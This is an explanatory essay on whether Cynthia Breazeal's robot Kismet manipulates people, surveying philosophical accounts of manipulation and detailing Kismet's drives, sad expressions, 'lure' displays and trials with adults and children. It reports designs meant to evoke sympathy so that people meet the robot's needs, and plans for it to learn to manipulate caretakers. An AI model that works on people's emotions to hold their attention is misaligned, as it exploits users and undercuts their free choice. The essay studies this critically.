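# Can a robot designed to keep people engaged be said to manipulate them?

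## The question, and what manipulation means between people

Kismet is a robot head that the engineer Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1990s. Its software simulated a need for company, and its face turned sad when people left it alone. Visitors who saw this tended to come over and talk to it, which satisfied the simulated need.

Calling this arrangement manipulative could mean that the robot itself manipulates people, that its makers use it to manipulate people, or that nobody ought to build such a machine. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago plants a handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife is unfaithful. Othello would have believed much less without the handkerchief, but only Iago manipulates him. If Kismet is like the handkerchief, then either its makers manipulate people or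 no one does. Whether a robot could itself manipulate people depends partly on whether manipulation requires an intention.

Whether manipulation is wrong is a separate question. In *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk warn against assuming that whatever is manipulative is immoral, because some manipulation may be harmless or even welcome, and because a technology may be objectionable for other reasons, such as coercing people. So it helps to know what manipulation is before asking who does it and when it is wrong. Philosophers have mostly worked that out using cases between people.

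### Between persuasion and coercion

Suppose you are spending a weekday evening at a friend's flat. At ten you say you have to be up early and ought to go. To make you stay longer, your friend goes quiet, answers in single words and looks hurt. She doesn't ask you to stay or give you a reason to. You end up staying until half past eleven.

Most people would call this manipulative, if only mildly. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that the philosopher Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, opens with ten tactics that people ordinarily call manipulative. They include charm, nagging, guilt trips, exaggeration, and making it clear that you will sulk or withdraw your friendship unless the other person gives way, which is commonly called emotional blackmail.

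*Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation, in its most general sense, as a means of getting a person to do something she was not at first inclined to do. That description fits the evening at the flat, but it also fits persuading someone with a good argument or threatening them with a gun. *Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) lists manipulation beside rational persuasion and coercion as one of several ways of influencing behaviour, and the difficulty is telling them apart.

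In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish two ways to influence a decision: changing the options a person has and changing how she understands them. Persuasion may do either, if it does so openly and leaves the choice with her. Your friend could have told you that an old acquaintance was dropping by at eleven. She could also have offered to drive you home, so that you would lose less sleep by staying. Susser and colleagues count an offer like this as persuasion too, since it is an incentive you can resist.

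Coercion removes every acceptable option except the one the coercer wants. If your friend threatened to send your employer something ruinous unless you stayed, you would stay, and you would know why. Coercion leaves a person's ability to make decisions intact and relies on it, because a threat works only on someone who understands it.

The sulk fits neither description, because your friend gave you no reasons to consider and you were free to walk out. In a broad sense, manipulation is influence on a person that is neither rational persuasion nor force.

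Almost everyone who writes on the subject thinks the definition needs something more. People dress up for a first date or a job interview, and although those clothes are poor evidence of what they are like day to day, few would call the habit manipulative. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs may put a smoker off smoking without telling him anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who counted all such influence as manipulation, and thought manipulation was always wrong, would have to conclude that rational argument is the only decent way to influence another person. Hardly anybody believes that, but writers disagree about what the definition should add.

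### Four accounts, and the friend who sulks

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence on people's decisions that those people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. Manipulators usually influence people this way by exploiting some weakness in how they decide, but on this account only the hiddenness is necessary.

They argue for it with two stories about martinis. You love martinis but should not drink. In one story, your friends parade the finest martinis in front of you until you have one. They say this is not manipulation, because you can see what your friends are doing and weigh it like anything else. In the other, different friends know that you plan to spend the evening drinking and that you worry about your weight. They post articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them, and you decide not to drink.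 These friends did manipulate you, even though you agree with the result. If you later learned why the articles had appeared, you would find that a choice you thought was your own had followed someone else's plan.

The account works best in cases like this and has more trouble with obvious influence. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides neither the nagging nor its purpose. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, draw on the philosopher Anne Barnhill to point out that we can be clearly aware that someone is manipulating us into guilt and still feel the guilt and act on it.

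Susser and colleagues reply that an open guilt trip is coercion if you cannot resist it, and that if you can resist it and don't, you have simply acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it stretches "coercion" to cover a guest who cannot bear a friend's silence, and it implies that emotional blackmail is not manipulation, which is what most speakers would first call it.

The hidden-influence account therefore implies that whether your friend manipulated you that evening at the flat depends on what you noticed. She did if you took her silence for real hurt with no purpose behind it, but not if you thought "she is sulking to keep me here" and stayed anyway. The same sulk could stop being manipulation once you had learned to recognise what she was doing.

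Noggle proposed a different account, now known as the trickery account, in a 1996 paper. He held that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief ought to be true, for example, and an emotion ought to suit the situation. Manipulative action is the attempt to make another person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, so lying is one kind of manipulation, aimed at belief. Noggle uses the manipulator's own standards, much as a liar is someone who says what he himself takes to be false, while other writers prefer objective standards. The model case is Iago, who gives Othello false beliefs and a jealousy that nothing Desdemona did would justify.

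On Noggle's account, your friend manipulates you if she tries to make you feel guilty while knowing you have done nothing to feel guilty about. Leaving at ten on a weekday doesn't wrong anyone, so the description probably fits. It fits even if you see through her, because the definition concerns what she attempts. But Susser and colleagues say that someone has manipulated you only if the influence affected your decision.

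Suppose instead that she just makes the room unpleasant and waits, without trying to make you feel guilty. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* uses a harsher case of the same type, in which a husband who cooks badly tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the food. The wife need not come to believe anything false, and alarm is a fitting response. Jongepier and Klenk point out that this sort of pressure may even give a person a good reason to comply. A sulk makes leaving more unpleasant, and you make no mistake in noticing that. Charm, nagging and peer pressure raise the same difficulty for the trickery account.

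The pressure account, which treats manipulation as non-coercive pressure, is best suited to these leftover cases. It has no single author, but Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave an early version in their 1986 history of informed consent. They imagined a doctor who lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that he needs the drug and could refuse it, but he takes it because refusing would be awkward and he wants to stay on good terms with her. Faden, Beauchamp and King placed such cases between persuasion, which involves no pressure, and coercion, which involves so much that resistance is hardly possible.

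The sulking friend is a clear example of manipulation on this account. She made leaving unpleasant for you in order to stop you, and it makes no difference whether you saw what she was doing or whether her hurt was real. But the account cannot explain Iago, who puts no pressure on Othello, or the friends with their articles about calories. For that reason, most of the philosophers who write about manipulative pressure claim only that pressure is enough for manipulation, and allow that manipulation comes in other forms. The notion of pressure is also imprecise. If your friend had said frankly "I'll be sad if you go", that too would have made it harder to leave, but few people would object. Klenk fairly complains that nobody has yet properly analysed what it is to pressure someone.

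Several philosophers, beginning with Joel Rudinow in 1978, have defined manipulation as trickery or pressure. This covers the cases but doesn't explain why we have one word for both. Noggle's answer, in a 2025 book, is that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure, he says, gets people to act against their own better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. For example, you thought you should go home to bed, but you stayed. However, you may instead have decided calmly that keeping the peace with an old friend was worth losing ninety minutes of sleep. Then you made no mistake, so on Noggle's new account she did not manipulate you, although she did exactly what she would have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the claim about akrasia will convince people.

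Klenk argues that manipulators share an attitude to their methods, which he calls negligence, or carelessness. They choose their means of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons to the person they are influencing. A means reveals reasons if it helps that person act on the reasons she has because she recognises them. Arguments can do this, and Klenk says explicitly that a picture or a display of emotion can too. He compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to avoid it, whereas a bullshitter is indifferent to it. Similarly, a persuader wants you to see your reasons and a coercer needs you to see at least one, the threat, but a manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether you see any.

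Klenk states this as two conditions, and a person manipulates if she breaks either of them:

- She would have chosen a different method if this one had not revealed reasons to the other person.
- The method she chose does reveal reasons to the other person.

The first condition covers a case from the philosopher Moti Gorin that seems to involve neither trickery nor pressure. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that her voters care a lot. She gives them sound arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters hold no false belief about the environment and feel no pressure. But she would have dropped the arguments at once if something else had polled better, and that strikes people as manipulative.

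Klenk writes that people sulk, charm and pressure others because a need to get what they want consumes them, whether or not they are conscious of it. If your friend sulked because sulking tends to work on you, she manipulated you. But perhaps she was lonely, her face showed it, and she would have told you in words if you hadn't noticed. Then her expression gave you a reason to stay, she cared that you had one, and by Klenk's conditions she did not manipulate you. The two cases may look identical, so an observer who wanted to tell them apart would have to know what your friend would have done if you had learned nothing from her sad face.

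The usual worry about this account is that it counts too much as manipulation. Someone who dresses up for a date because it works, without considering what it reveals, would seem to be a manipulator. Klenk accepts such results. On his view, lovers, parents and bantering friends manipulate one another all the time, often harmlessly. In their joint survey, Jongepier and Klenk concede that the account may be rather far from how people ordinarily use the word, and they leave undecided whether careless influence between people who owe each other no such care is benign manipulation or not manipulation at all. The second condition also looks too strong, at least if read literally. Someone who sincerely tries to explain her reasons, but does it so badly that she reveals nothing, breaks that condition even though she is hardly careless.

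Because each of the four accounts still faces a counterexample, some philosophers have given up on defining manipulation. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no feature on the usual list, from deceptiveness to pressure, is either necessary or sufficient. Shlomo Cohen, in a 2025 book, treats influence as more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles clear cases. Barnhill more practically suggests asking which feature of the influence provoked the charge, and then whether influence with that feature is objectionable. This seems right for the sulking friend. People who disagree about whether to call her manipulative will usually agree about what she did, and the facts they argue over (what you could see, whether the guilt was deserved, what you would lose by leaving, why she chose that method) matter whichever word they choose.

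### Whether manipulation is always wrong

To tell your friend that she manipulated you is to criticise her. That could be because wrongness is part of the word's meaning, as it is with "murder", though few philosophers define manipulation as wrongful influence. Ackerman's observations give some support to that definition, since several of the features that people associate with manipulation, such as deceptiveness or using others for one's own benefit, seem bad in themselves. Allen Wood has argued directly against it. He thinks moral argument should start from facts about what someone did and then show why those facts count against it. If "manipulation" just meant "wrongful influence", a person who asked what was wrong with social media would learn very little from being told that it manipulates people. Wood also describes a politician whom we might well applaud for getting rid of a heckler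 by skilful manipulation when he could have called security to drag the man out.

Wood therefore wants "manipulation" to be a neutral description. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He argues that people use many non-rational means to calm one another's insecurities and get past awkward moments, and that social life would be much worse if they stopped. He thinks manipulation seems bad only because the examples that come to mind are extreme. Even if most of this is right, he seems to have changed the subject a little, because people who complain of manipulation are rarely complaining about tact. Anyone who uses a neutral definition also still has to explain what makes some manipulation wrong.

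At the other extreme is the view that manipulation is always wrong. Few people defend it, for much the same reason that few agree with Kant that one may never lie. Most of us would want an interrogator to manipulate a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, if the interrogator could.

The more common view is that manipulation always counts against an action but that other considerations can outweigh it. Susser and colleagues say that manipulating a kidnapper to save the victim may be justified, but that it is still manipulation and still does a real harm, which one must weigh against the benefit. Marcia Baron's position is slightly more permissive. She holds that there is a presumption against manipulation, which strong enough reasons can override, but that in some settings the presumption doesn't apply, so manipulation there needs no justification. Plausible examples are a play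 that works on the audience's feelings and a feint in a football match.

If you had instead drunk most of a bottle of wine that evening at the flat and were reaching for your car keys, hardly anyone would blame your friend for sulking until you stayed the night. Baron gives letting a guest drive home drunk as an example of interfering too little, the vice opposite to manipulativeness. Even so, it would have been better for your friend to tell you that you were in no state to drive. Susser and colleagues have this remaining preference for the honest method in mind when they speak of a harm to be weighed, and the preference is hard to explain if manipulation is as innocent as Cohen makes it out to be. For the ordinary weekday version, Jongepier and Klenk remark in passing that sulking to get your way is always bad and comforting a friend is fine, though both are arguably manipulative.

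People resent manipulation even when it does them good, so the lost sleep cannot fully explain why it is bad. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that the deeper harm is the loss of autonomy, a person's capacity to make decisions she can regard as her own. Sarah Buss, by contrast, argues that the manipulated person still makes her own choice, and that if autonomy ruled out manipulation, it would also rule out much of courtship. Claudia Mills suggests that manipulation is insulting because the manipulator treats reasons only as tools for influencing someone, and will use a bad reason as readily as a good one if it works.

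Patricia Greenspan proposes that wrongful manipulation breaks the terms of a particular relationship. This seems to come closest to explaining why the sulk hurts, since friends are supposed to be able to ask for what they want. It would also explain why the standard varies with the people involved, as Klenk notices it does between parents and children. Parents steer a toddler with little regard for whether the toddler understands why, and we expect them to give more reasons as the child grows up.

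### Holding someone's attention

Nothing so far makes it wrong to want someone to stay. Your friend's aim was innocent, and the objections were all to how she pursued it. The same distinction between aim and method applies to engagement, which means starting to interact with a system, continuing, and coming back to it. Designers often measure it in minutes spent or messages sent.

Holding people's attention is part of a good teacher's job. Suppose a physics teacher holds up a heavy ball and a light one, asks which will land first, has everyone in the class commit to an answer, and lets go. She wants her pupils to keep watching and to come back next week curious. None of the four accounts gives grounds for saying that she manipulates them. They can see that she is trying to interest them, their curiosity suits its object, nobody punishes them for looking away, and she chose the demonstration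 because it shows why falling bodies are worth thinking about. If it only amused them, she would look for another. A colleague might keep his class just as quiet by looking hurt whenever someone yawns, and the accounts would differ about him much as they do about the friend.

Susser and colleagues describe a commercial example from Uber, the ride-hailing company, which does best when many drivers are on the road. When drivers tried to log off at the end of a shift, the app might show a message that demand was high, or that they were a few dollars short of some arbitrary sum for the day. Susser and colleagues regard these prompts as attempts to exploit people's well-documented preoccupation with reaching goals. Two drivers might each stay out for another hour, one because she has learned that a concert is about to end nearby and fares will go up, the other because he wants to see his total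 reach $330. The company's records would show the same extra hour for both.

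## How Kismet got people to meet its needs

Kismet had to ask for things without words. It detected the tone of a person's voice, answered in babble, and otherwise communicated by moving its eyes, ears, brows, lips and neck. Breazeal (2003), in *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots*, describes the finished head as about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with 21 independent movements, 15 of them for the facial features.

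Cynthia Breazeal modelled Kismet's behaviour on a baby's, and her fellow student Brian Scassellati helped to build its vision system. Their paper *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* cites the psychologist Colwyn Trevarthen, who studied mothers face to face with young infants. The mothers talked about what the baby felt, said and thought, and seldom about what they had to do for it. Trevarthen concluded that a baby's movements acquire meaning because adults interpret them consistently, whether or not the baby intends anything. Breazeal hoped that people would interpret a robot's movements in the same way, and in her papers she calls the person in front of Kismet its caregiver.

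### Telling people from toys

Kismet had a colour camera in each eye, and its software searched the pictures for movement, strong colour and faces, all of which draw a baby's gaze. It found movement by comparing each frame with the one before and marking the regions that had changed. It found colour by looking for patches of saturated red, green, blue or yellow.

Finding a face took more work. Breazeal and Scassellati explain in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker* that the program moved a template of 14 by 16 pixels across the picture and compared the brightness of pairs of regions within it. Eyes, for example, are usually darker than the skin around them, whatever the lighting. The program accepted a patch as a face if at least ten of eleven essential comparisons and eight of twelve others gave the expected result. The method found 34 of the faces in 48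 standard photographs, and it missed the man with a full beard every time. It did better with live people, who tended to face the robot and move about until it detected them, but it also mistook a plush cow for a person.

Kismet treated anything moving with a face as a person and anything moving and colourful as a toy. Its software chose where to look by multiplying each detector's output by a weight, adding the results, and lowering the score of whatever Kismet had already been looking at for a while. The eyes jumped to whatever scored highest. The weights changed with the robot's needs. When Kismet had gone without company, faces counted for more, so a face could outscore a toy that was brighter or moving faster.

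### The three drives

In Kismet, a drive was a number that represented a need. The social drive represented a need for people, the stimulation drive a need for toys and other objects, and the fatigue drive a need for rest. Each ranged from −2000 to 2000. For the first two, a large positive value meant the robot was getting too little of what it needed, and a large negative value meant it was getting too much. The homeostatic regime, the range in which the need counted as satisfied, lay between these extremes. Breazeal took the idea from the study of animals, whose bodies keep their temperature and fluids within limits. A drive drifted upwards when nothing satisfied it, as hunger grows between meals.

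Breazeal and Scassellati use one formula for drives, emotions and behaviours alike:

$$x = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \cdot i_j\right) + b$$

Here *x* is the activation of the process, or how strongly it is running. Each *i* is an input, which may come from the cameras or another process, and each *w* is that input's weight. A positive weight raises the activation and a negative weight lowers it. The constant *b* is a bias, which makes a process easier or harder to set off.

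As the social drive rose, it strengthened a behaviour called *socialize*, which lowered the drive once active. This behaviour could not start until the cameras detected a face at a reasonable intensity, which depended on how close the face was and how much it moved.

The paper gives the formula without the weights, so the following numbers are invented to show how such a loop behaves. Suppose that each time step adds 200 to the social drive, and that *socialize*, when it is running, takes away a fifth of its own activation:

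new drive = old drive + 200 − 0.2 × *socialize*

Suppose also that the activation of *socialize* is the intensity of the face plus the current level of the drive, or just the intensity of the face when the drive is below zero. The satisfied range runs from −400 to 400. The 400 is borrowed from the published trials of the stimulation drive. At first nobody is there. Then a woman sits down in front of Kismet and moves gently, which gives a face intensity of 1000.

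| Step | In front of Kismet | *Socialize* | Social drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nobody | 0 | 400 |
| 1 | nobody | 0 | 600 |
| 2 | nobody | 0 | 800 |
| 3 | nobody | 0 | 1000 |
| 4 | woman, moving gently | 2000 | 800 |
| 5 | woman, moving gently | 1800 | 640 |
| 6 | woman, moving gently | 1640 | 512 |
| 7 | woman, moving gently | 1512 | 410 |
| 8 | woman, moving gently | 1410 | 328 |

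By step 8 the drive is back in range. If she carries on as before, it loses a fifth of its value at each step and settles near zero. Then she starts swaying from side to side, which raises the intensity of her face to 1800. Each step now adds 200 and takes away 360, so the drive goes from zero to −160, −320 and −480. The drive is now below the satisfied range, and she can bring it back by turning away.

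### How a drive reached the face

Kismet's internal state could affect people only because the robot showed it on its face. The software summed up that state in three quantities. Arousal ran from low to high, valence from negative to positive, and stance from closed, as if shrinking away from something, to open. Together they gave a point in a three-dimensional space, which the designers had divided into regions named after emotions. Happiness had positive valence and moderate arousal, while sadness had negative valence and low arousal. The software found the region whose centre was closest to the current point and moved the face into the matching expression.

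Breazeal's *Robot in Society* describes how Kismet's drives changed its arousal and valence. A shortage lowered both, so the robot looked bored and then sad. An excess lowered valence but raised arousal, so it looked agitated. When a drive was in its satisfied range, both moved towards the middle. Valence also rose when a behaviour reached its goal and fell as it kept failing, so if Kismet searched for a person without finding one, it looked steadily more frustrated.

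Breazeal designed Kismet to make its needs easy to read. Only the drive that Kismet was currently trying to satisfy could influence its expression, because people would have learned little about what to do from a face that mixed several needs. Breazeal's doctoral thesis, *Sociable Machines* (2000), adds that an emotion needed less activation to show on the face than to trigger an action. If someone shook a toy too close to the robot, it looked frightened before it pulled away, so a person who had not meant to frighten it had time to stop.

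### Seeking, engaging and avoiding

Kismet's software chose an action in three rounds. In each round it compared the activations of several behaviours and ran the strongest. The first round settled which drive to serve, since the robot could serve only one at a time. If the social drive won, the second round was between three behaviours:

- *Seek person* was strongest when the robot was short of company and saw no face.
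- *Engage person* was strongest when a face was in view at a comfortable intensity.
- *Avoid person* was strongest when the social drive had gone too far the other way and someone was still moving vigorously in front of the robot.

The third round determined Kismet's specific actions. When seeking a person, Kismet looked around, or turned towards a face if it could see one. Once the two were looking at each other, it greeted the person by wiggling its ears, and then played. When avoiding someone, it looked away. The stimulation drive had the same three behaviours for toys.

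By the time of the thesis, Breazeal had added a way of calling people over. If someone stood between four and seven feet away, too far for face-to-face play, Kismet fixed its gaze on them, leaned forward, waggled its ears noisily and babbled in an excited voice. Then it sat back with its brows raised and waited. If the person stayed where they were, it repeated the display. Breazeal writes that the purpose was to "lure" the person to about three feet away. If they came, Kismet smiled and moved its ears more gently.

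Kismet encouraged a visitor in two ways. Its unhappy face gave her something to put right, and it looked happy when she did. The sulking friend at the flat used only the unhappy face, unless she cheered up at half past ten.

### Two trials, second by second

Breazeal and Scassellati published a record of about 130 seconds that Kismet spent with a caregiver. At the start nobody was in view, and the robot displayed sadness. Within eight seconds it began moving its eyes to look for a face. At about ten seconds it found one and made a large eye movement to look straight at it. A second later it wiggled its ears in greeting, and from the twelfth second the two played.

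At about 28 seconds the caregiver moved out of view. Kismet quickly looked sad again and searched until the caregiver came back at about 42 seconds. They played until the robot habituated, meaning that a sight it had watched for some time stopped holding its attention. From 60 to 75 seconds it looked interested and followed a toy the caregiver had brought out. Then it habituated to the toy too and turned back to the caregiver, before returning to the toy at about 100 seconds.

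Breazeal and Scassellati compare this with five phases other researchers had identified in play between three-month-old babies and adults: initiation, mutual orientation, greeting, play and disengagement. Kismet's phases resulted from its drives, its habituation and the caregiver's movements, and no part of the program listed them in order.

The second trial lasted about 50 seconds. Kismet again began by looking sad and searching. The caregiver presented a toy at about 13 seconds, and Kismet's eyes and neck followed it back and forth. The stimulation drive was satisfied by about 20 seconds. At about 35 seconds the toy's movement became too much, and Kismet's face showed displeasure and then fear as the drive moved into its overwhelmed range. At 44 seconds (38 in the thesis), Kismet turned its neck sharply enough to lose sight of the toy, and the drive began to drift back to normal.

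Both records are good evidence of how the machine worked, but much weaker evidence about the people. The graphs plot the robot's drives, behaviours, emotions and joint positions, so they don't show why the caregiver came back at 42 seconds. In her thesis, Breazeal writes of the longer trial that the sad expression brings out nurturing responses in the caregiver. She may well be right, but the trial had no comparison with a Kismet whose face stayed blank, and the person may simply have been following a plan. In the similar trials in the paper on infant-like interaction, the person was an experimenter who approached, swayed and turned away to see what the robot would do.

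### Three people who had never met the robot

The thesis also reports studies with untrained people. Some tested whether these people could read Kismet's expressions, and others tested whether the robot could recognise praise, scolding, comfort or a call for attention in a voice. The study of turn-taking in conversation bears most directly on who adjusted to whom.

Breazeal invited two women and a man, aged 25 to 28, and asked them simply to talk to Kismet while a camera recorded them. After each burst of babble, the robot leaned forward, raised its brows and looked at the person's face to cue them to speak. It pricked up its ears when it heard a voice. When the person had finished, it leaned back, looked away and babbled again. If the person said nothing for about eight seconds, it took another turn to try to restart the exchange.

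At first the visitors spoke in long phrases and expected an immediate answer, so they and the robot kept interrupting each other. Within a couple of exchanges they began to use shorter phrases, wait longer and watch for the robot's signals. One visitor's conversation ran for 7 seconds before the first breakdown, 21 seconds before the second and 44 before the third, then ran smoothly for the last 37 seconds of the session. Another visitor's progress was less even, with an 18-second stretch between stretches of 53 and 58 seconds, but the last stretch was the longest, at 80 seconds or more. Over all three sessions, about 82 per cent of the speaking turns passed without an interruption, a prompt or a longer breakdown.

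People usually answer each other after about a quarter of a second, whereas Kismet needed between half a second and one and a half seconds, and it needed more time after a long sentence. Breazeal says outright that its signals got people to slow down and shorten their speech, and that this helped it hear them. Kismet could not stop babbling once it had begun, and when it and a visitor started at the same time, the visitor stopped and let it finish.

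Only three people were studied, and some of the change may have been the adjustment anyone makes to a delay on a telephone line. Still, the finding is less open to doubt than the claim about sadness, because the recordings show what the visitors did. The influence is also milder. The visitors could learn how Kismet worked, and wait for it to lean back before they spoke, without feeling sorry for it.

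### An upper limit on contact

Kismet's social drive had a satisfied range, and when contact pushed the drive out of that range, the robot tried to reduce the contact. A designer who wanted as much contact as possible could instead have made the robot maximize the time a person spent in front of it.

Breazeal and Scassellati tested this with an experimenter's face. For about 50 seconds the experimenter made small head movements, like those of a person in conversation, and Kismet looked interested and happy. Then she swayed back and forth for half a minute. The social drive fell towards −1800, and the robot's face showed disgust, then disgust mixed with anger. When she turned away, the drive recovered and Kismet looked interested again. Later she turned away for longer, and the sadness returned.

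The plush cow produced the same pattern, since the program treated it as a person. The cow satisfied the social drive when it faced the robot and moved gently, but when its back was turned Kismet had too little social stimulation. In another trial, the experimenter kept swinging the cow after the robot displayed expressions of disgust and anger. After about 30 seconds the drive reached its limit and Kismet went to sleep, which shut out all stimuli.

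Kismet's fatigue drive also led it to sleep. In one recording, Kismet fell asleep at 95 seconds because nobody was interacting with it. Later, a person kept playing with it after the drive had passed the level for sleep. The play kept Kismet awake, and it grew angry until it looked like a child having a tantrum. When the drive came close to its maximum, Kismet fell asleep despite the play.

This is regulation, which means holding a quantity within limits, rather than maximisation, which means pushing it as high as possible. The upper limit applied chiefly to intensity, meaning how close a person came and how fast they moved, so a calm visitor could stay for a long while without overfilling the social drive. Breazeal wanted the software to prolong an exchange that was going well, and she designed it to sustain one for about twenty minutes before the other drives took over. Kismet then became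 distracted and fussy, and people tended to bring out a toy. The toy met the stimulation drive and kept people there, because somebody had to hold it.

The limit also protected the robot more than the visitor. Kismet had trouble finding the eyes in a face that was too close and could not follow a toy that moved too fast. The limit would not have helped a visitor who needed to leave.

Kismet could meet its "needs" without visitors, although its face suggested that it depended on them. Sleep restored all three of its drives, including the social drive, to their satisfied ranges.

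### What the designers said they were doing

Breazeal and her colleagues openly described how Kismet influenced people. The abstract of *How to build robots that make friends and influence people* says that the robot "exploits natural human social tendencies" to convey intentionality, by which Breazeal and Scassellati mean that the person must come to believe that the robot has beliefs, desires and intentions. The abstract of *Robot in Society* says that the design enables Kismet to "socially influence its human caregiver into satisfying its goals". A table in the thesis lists the function of each emotion. Sorrow is meant to "evoke sympathy and attention from caregiver", and anger is meant to show displeasure so that the caregiver will behave differently.

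Breazeal was just as frank that only software lay behind Kismet's expressions. In a footnote to *Robot in Society*, she explains that Kismet's "emotions" are computational processes and that she was not trying to give it emotions "in the human sense". She writes more bluntly in her thesis, "Kismet is not conscious, so it does not have feelings."

The intentional stance, an idea Breazeal borrows from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, offers a way to reconcile the two. It means explaining what something does by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. She thinks a robot need not have any in the human sense, as long as people can predict it reliably in those terms. A visitor who thinks "it looks sad because nobody is with it, and it will brighten up if I go over" predicts Kismet correctly. It would be a mistake, though, to think that Kismet is suffering, and it is strange to evoke sympathy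 for a machine that the visitor knows cannot suffer. The intentional stance therefore explains the design of the signals better than it explains that entry in the table.

Breazeal's reasons for building the robot this way were mostly practical. One was ease of use. She expected robots to move into homes and hospitals, among people who had no training but already knew how to deal with a face. She relied on experiments by Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass, who found that people are polite to computers, like being complimented by them, and afterwards deny having treated them as anything but machines. They thought that suppressing these habits takes more effort than following them. Breazeal's working assumption was that most people would accept a machine with rich social behaviour and would enjoy using it more.

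Her other reason was teaching. A robot learning a task in an ordinary room must work out which of the things it sees matter, which movements to try, and whether it has succeeded. A person can help by drawing its attention to the right object, demonstrating the movement, and smiling or frowning at the result. The robot's facial expressions help the person teach, because a good teacher slows down when a pupil looks lost. The drives had a middle range so that Kismet would be satisfied in the conditions its designers thought best for learning, with enough going on to challenge it but not so much that it could not follow.

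Breazeal foresaw that people might empathise with such robots, care for them and bond with them. But she thought real emotional ties were still a long way off, and that the more immediate danger was a robot that annoyed people by falling short of what its appearance led them to expect. She gave Kismet an infant's face partly to keep those expectations low.

In a 2003 article, *Toward sociable robots*, she placed Kismet among other machines by dividing social robots into four classes:

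- Socially evocative robots encourage people to treat them as if they were alive, as a toy pet does, but go no further in responding to them.
- Robots with a social interface use speech, gestures or expressions to communicate, with little social understanding behind them.
- Socially receptive robots can also learn from people, for instance by imitation, but wait for people to approach them.
- Sociable robots seek people out, in order to satisfy internal social aims of their own.

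Cynthia Breazeal used Kismet as her example of a sociable robot, one that was supposed to engage people for their benefit as well as its own. She therefore did not think of its aims as competing with theirs. Apart from enjoyment, people were to gain a machine that they could eventually teach.

Kismet did not yet learn how to get people to meet its needs. Breazeal and Scassellati wrote of exchanges in which the robot "learns how to manipulate the caretaker into satisfying its internal drives", much as a baby discovers that different cries bring different responses. They were describing a plan, and at the end of the same paper they leave learning for future work. *Robot in Society* calls it work in progress. The thesis lays the groundwork but again puts off the learning itself, and in 2003 Breazeal was still writing that Kismet would eventually learn from people. In these accounts, the designers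 set the links between drives and expressions by hand. Kismet could not find out that one visitor responded to a sad face and another to waggling ears, and it would have gone on looking sad in an empty room even if the look had never brought anyone over.

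## Children with Kismet, Cog and toys that need care

Breazeal's trials of Kismet involved only a few people, some of them experimenters following a plan. In the summer of 2001, sixty children came to MIT to play with Kismet or with Cog, a humanoid robot with a head, torso and arms. Sherry Turkle, a clinical psychologist and ethnographer at MIT, ran the study with Breazeal and Brian Scassellati, Cog's chief developer. Turkle and her research assistant Olivia Dasté analysed what the children said and did.

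Turkle, Breazeal and colleagues, in *Encounters with Kismet and Cog*, call both robots relational artifacts, meaning objects that present themselves as having states of mind that change with how people treat them. Such an object seems to want attention, to have needs, and to be pleased when someone meets those needs. The term covers cheap toys as well as research robots, and it doesn't require the object to have any states of mind.

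### Twenty minutes with a robot

The researchers posted invitations through summer programmes and community organisations, and interested families got in touch. Each child spent about 20 minutes one to one with a robot, with at least one clinical researcher and one roboticist present. A researcher then interviewed the child, asking among other things whether the robot was alive and whether it could be a friend. The children later returned for a group session of about half an hour, where they could question the roboticist.

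Turkle and colleagues describe the work as exploratory. It had no control group, and they mostly report what "most" or "many" children did, without counts. Their abstract gives the children's ages as 8 to 13, but several of the children they describe are five, six or seven. Turkle (2007) gives the range as 5 to 13 in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*. The discrepancy matters because a five-year-old and a twelve-year-old may mean different things when they say a robot is alive.

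The robots often malfunctioned. One of Cog's arms didn't work all summer, and at various times Kismet had trouble seeing, hearing or speaking. When it worked, Kismet could by then repeat a word on request, so children spent much of their time trying to get it to say its name, and they kept trying when it failed.

Ten-year-old Marianne asked Kismet "How are you doing?" again and again, more gently each time, until it babbled something. She apologised for not having heard, put her ear near its mouth and repeated the question. Later she sang it the alphabet and played peek-a-boo. Many children, especially girls, treated Kismet like a baby in this way. Others lost their tempers. Twelve-year-old Jerome covered Kismet's cameras, shouted at it and pushed a pen into its mouth, but he didn't give up on it either.

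The children explained Kismet's silence by saying that it was deaf, shy, asleep with its eyes open, or speaking Korean. Some children took the silence personally. Jonathan, an eight-year-old whose older brothers beat him up, had told the researchers that he wanted a robot friend to confide in. At first he heard words in Kismet's babble and said that he was teaching it. When it stopped talking, he suggested that it was bored, then that it couldn't hear him properly, and finally that it liked his brothers better.

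Discover retells a similar story from Turkle's book *Alone Together*. A twelve-year-old called Estelle decided that Kismet had gone quiet because it didn't like her, and went off sullenly to eat the researchers' snacks. The team held an emergency meeting about the ethics of exposing a child to a robot whose faults made it seem uninterested in her.

Breazeal designed Kismet's sad face as a signal, but the robot's silence that day was a fault. Nobody had tried to make Estelle feel rejected, so on most accounts of manipulation, nobody manipulated her. The design still contributed to what she felt. A child doesn't feel disliked when a light bulb fails, but Kismet had a face that responded to people, so its silence looked deliberate.

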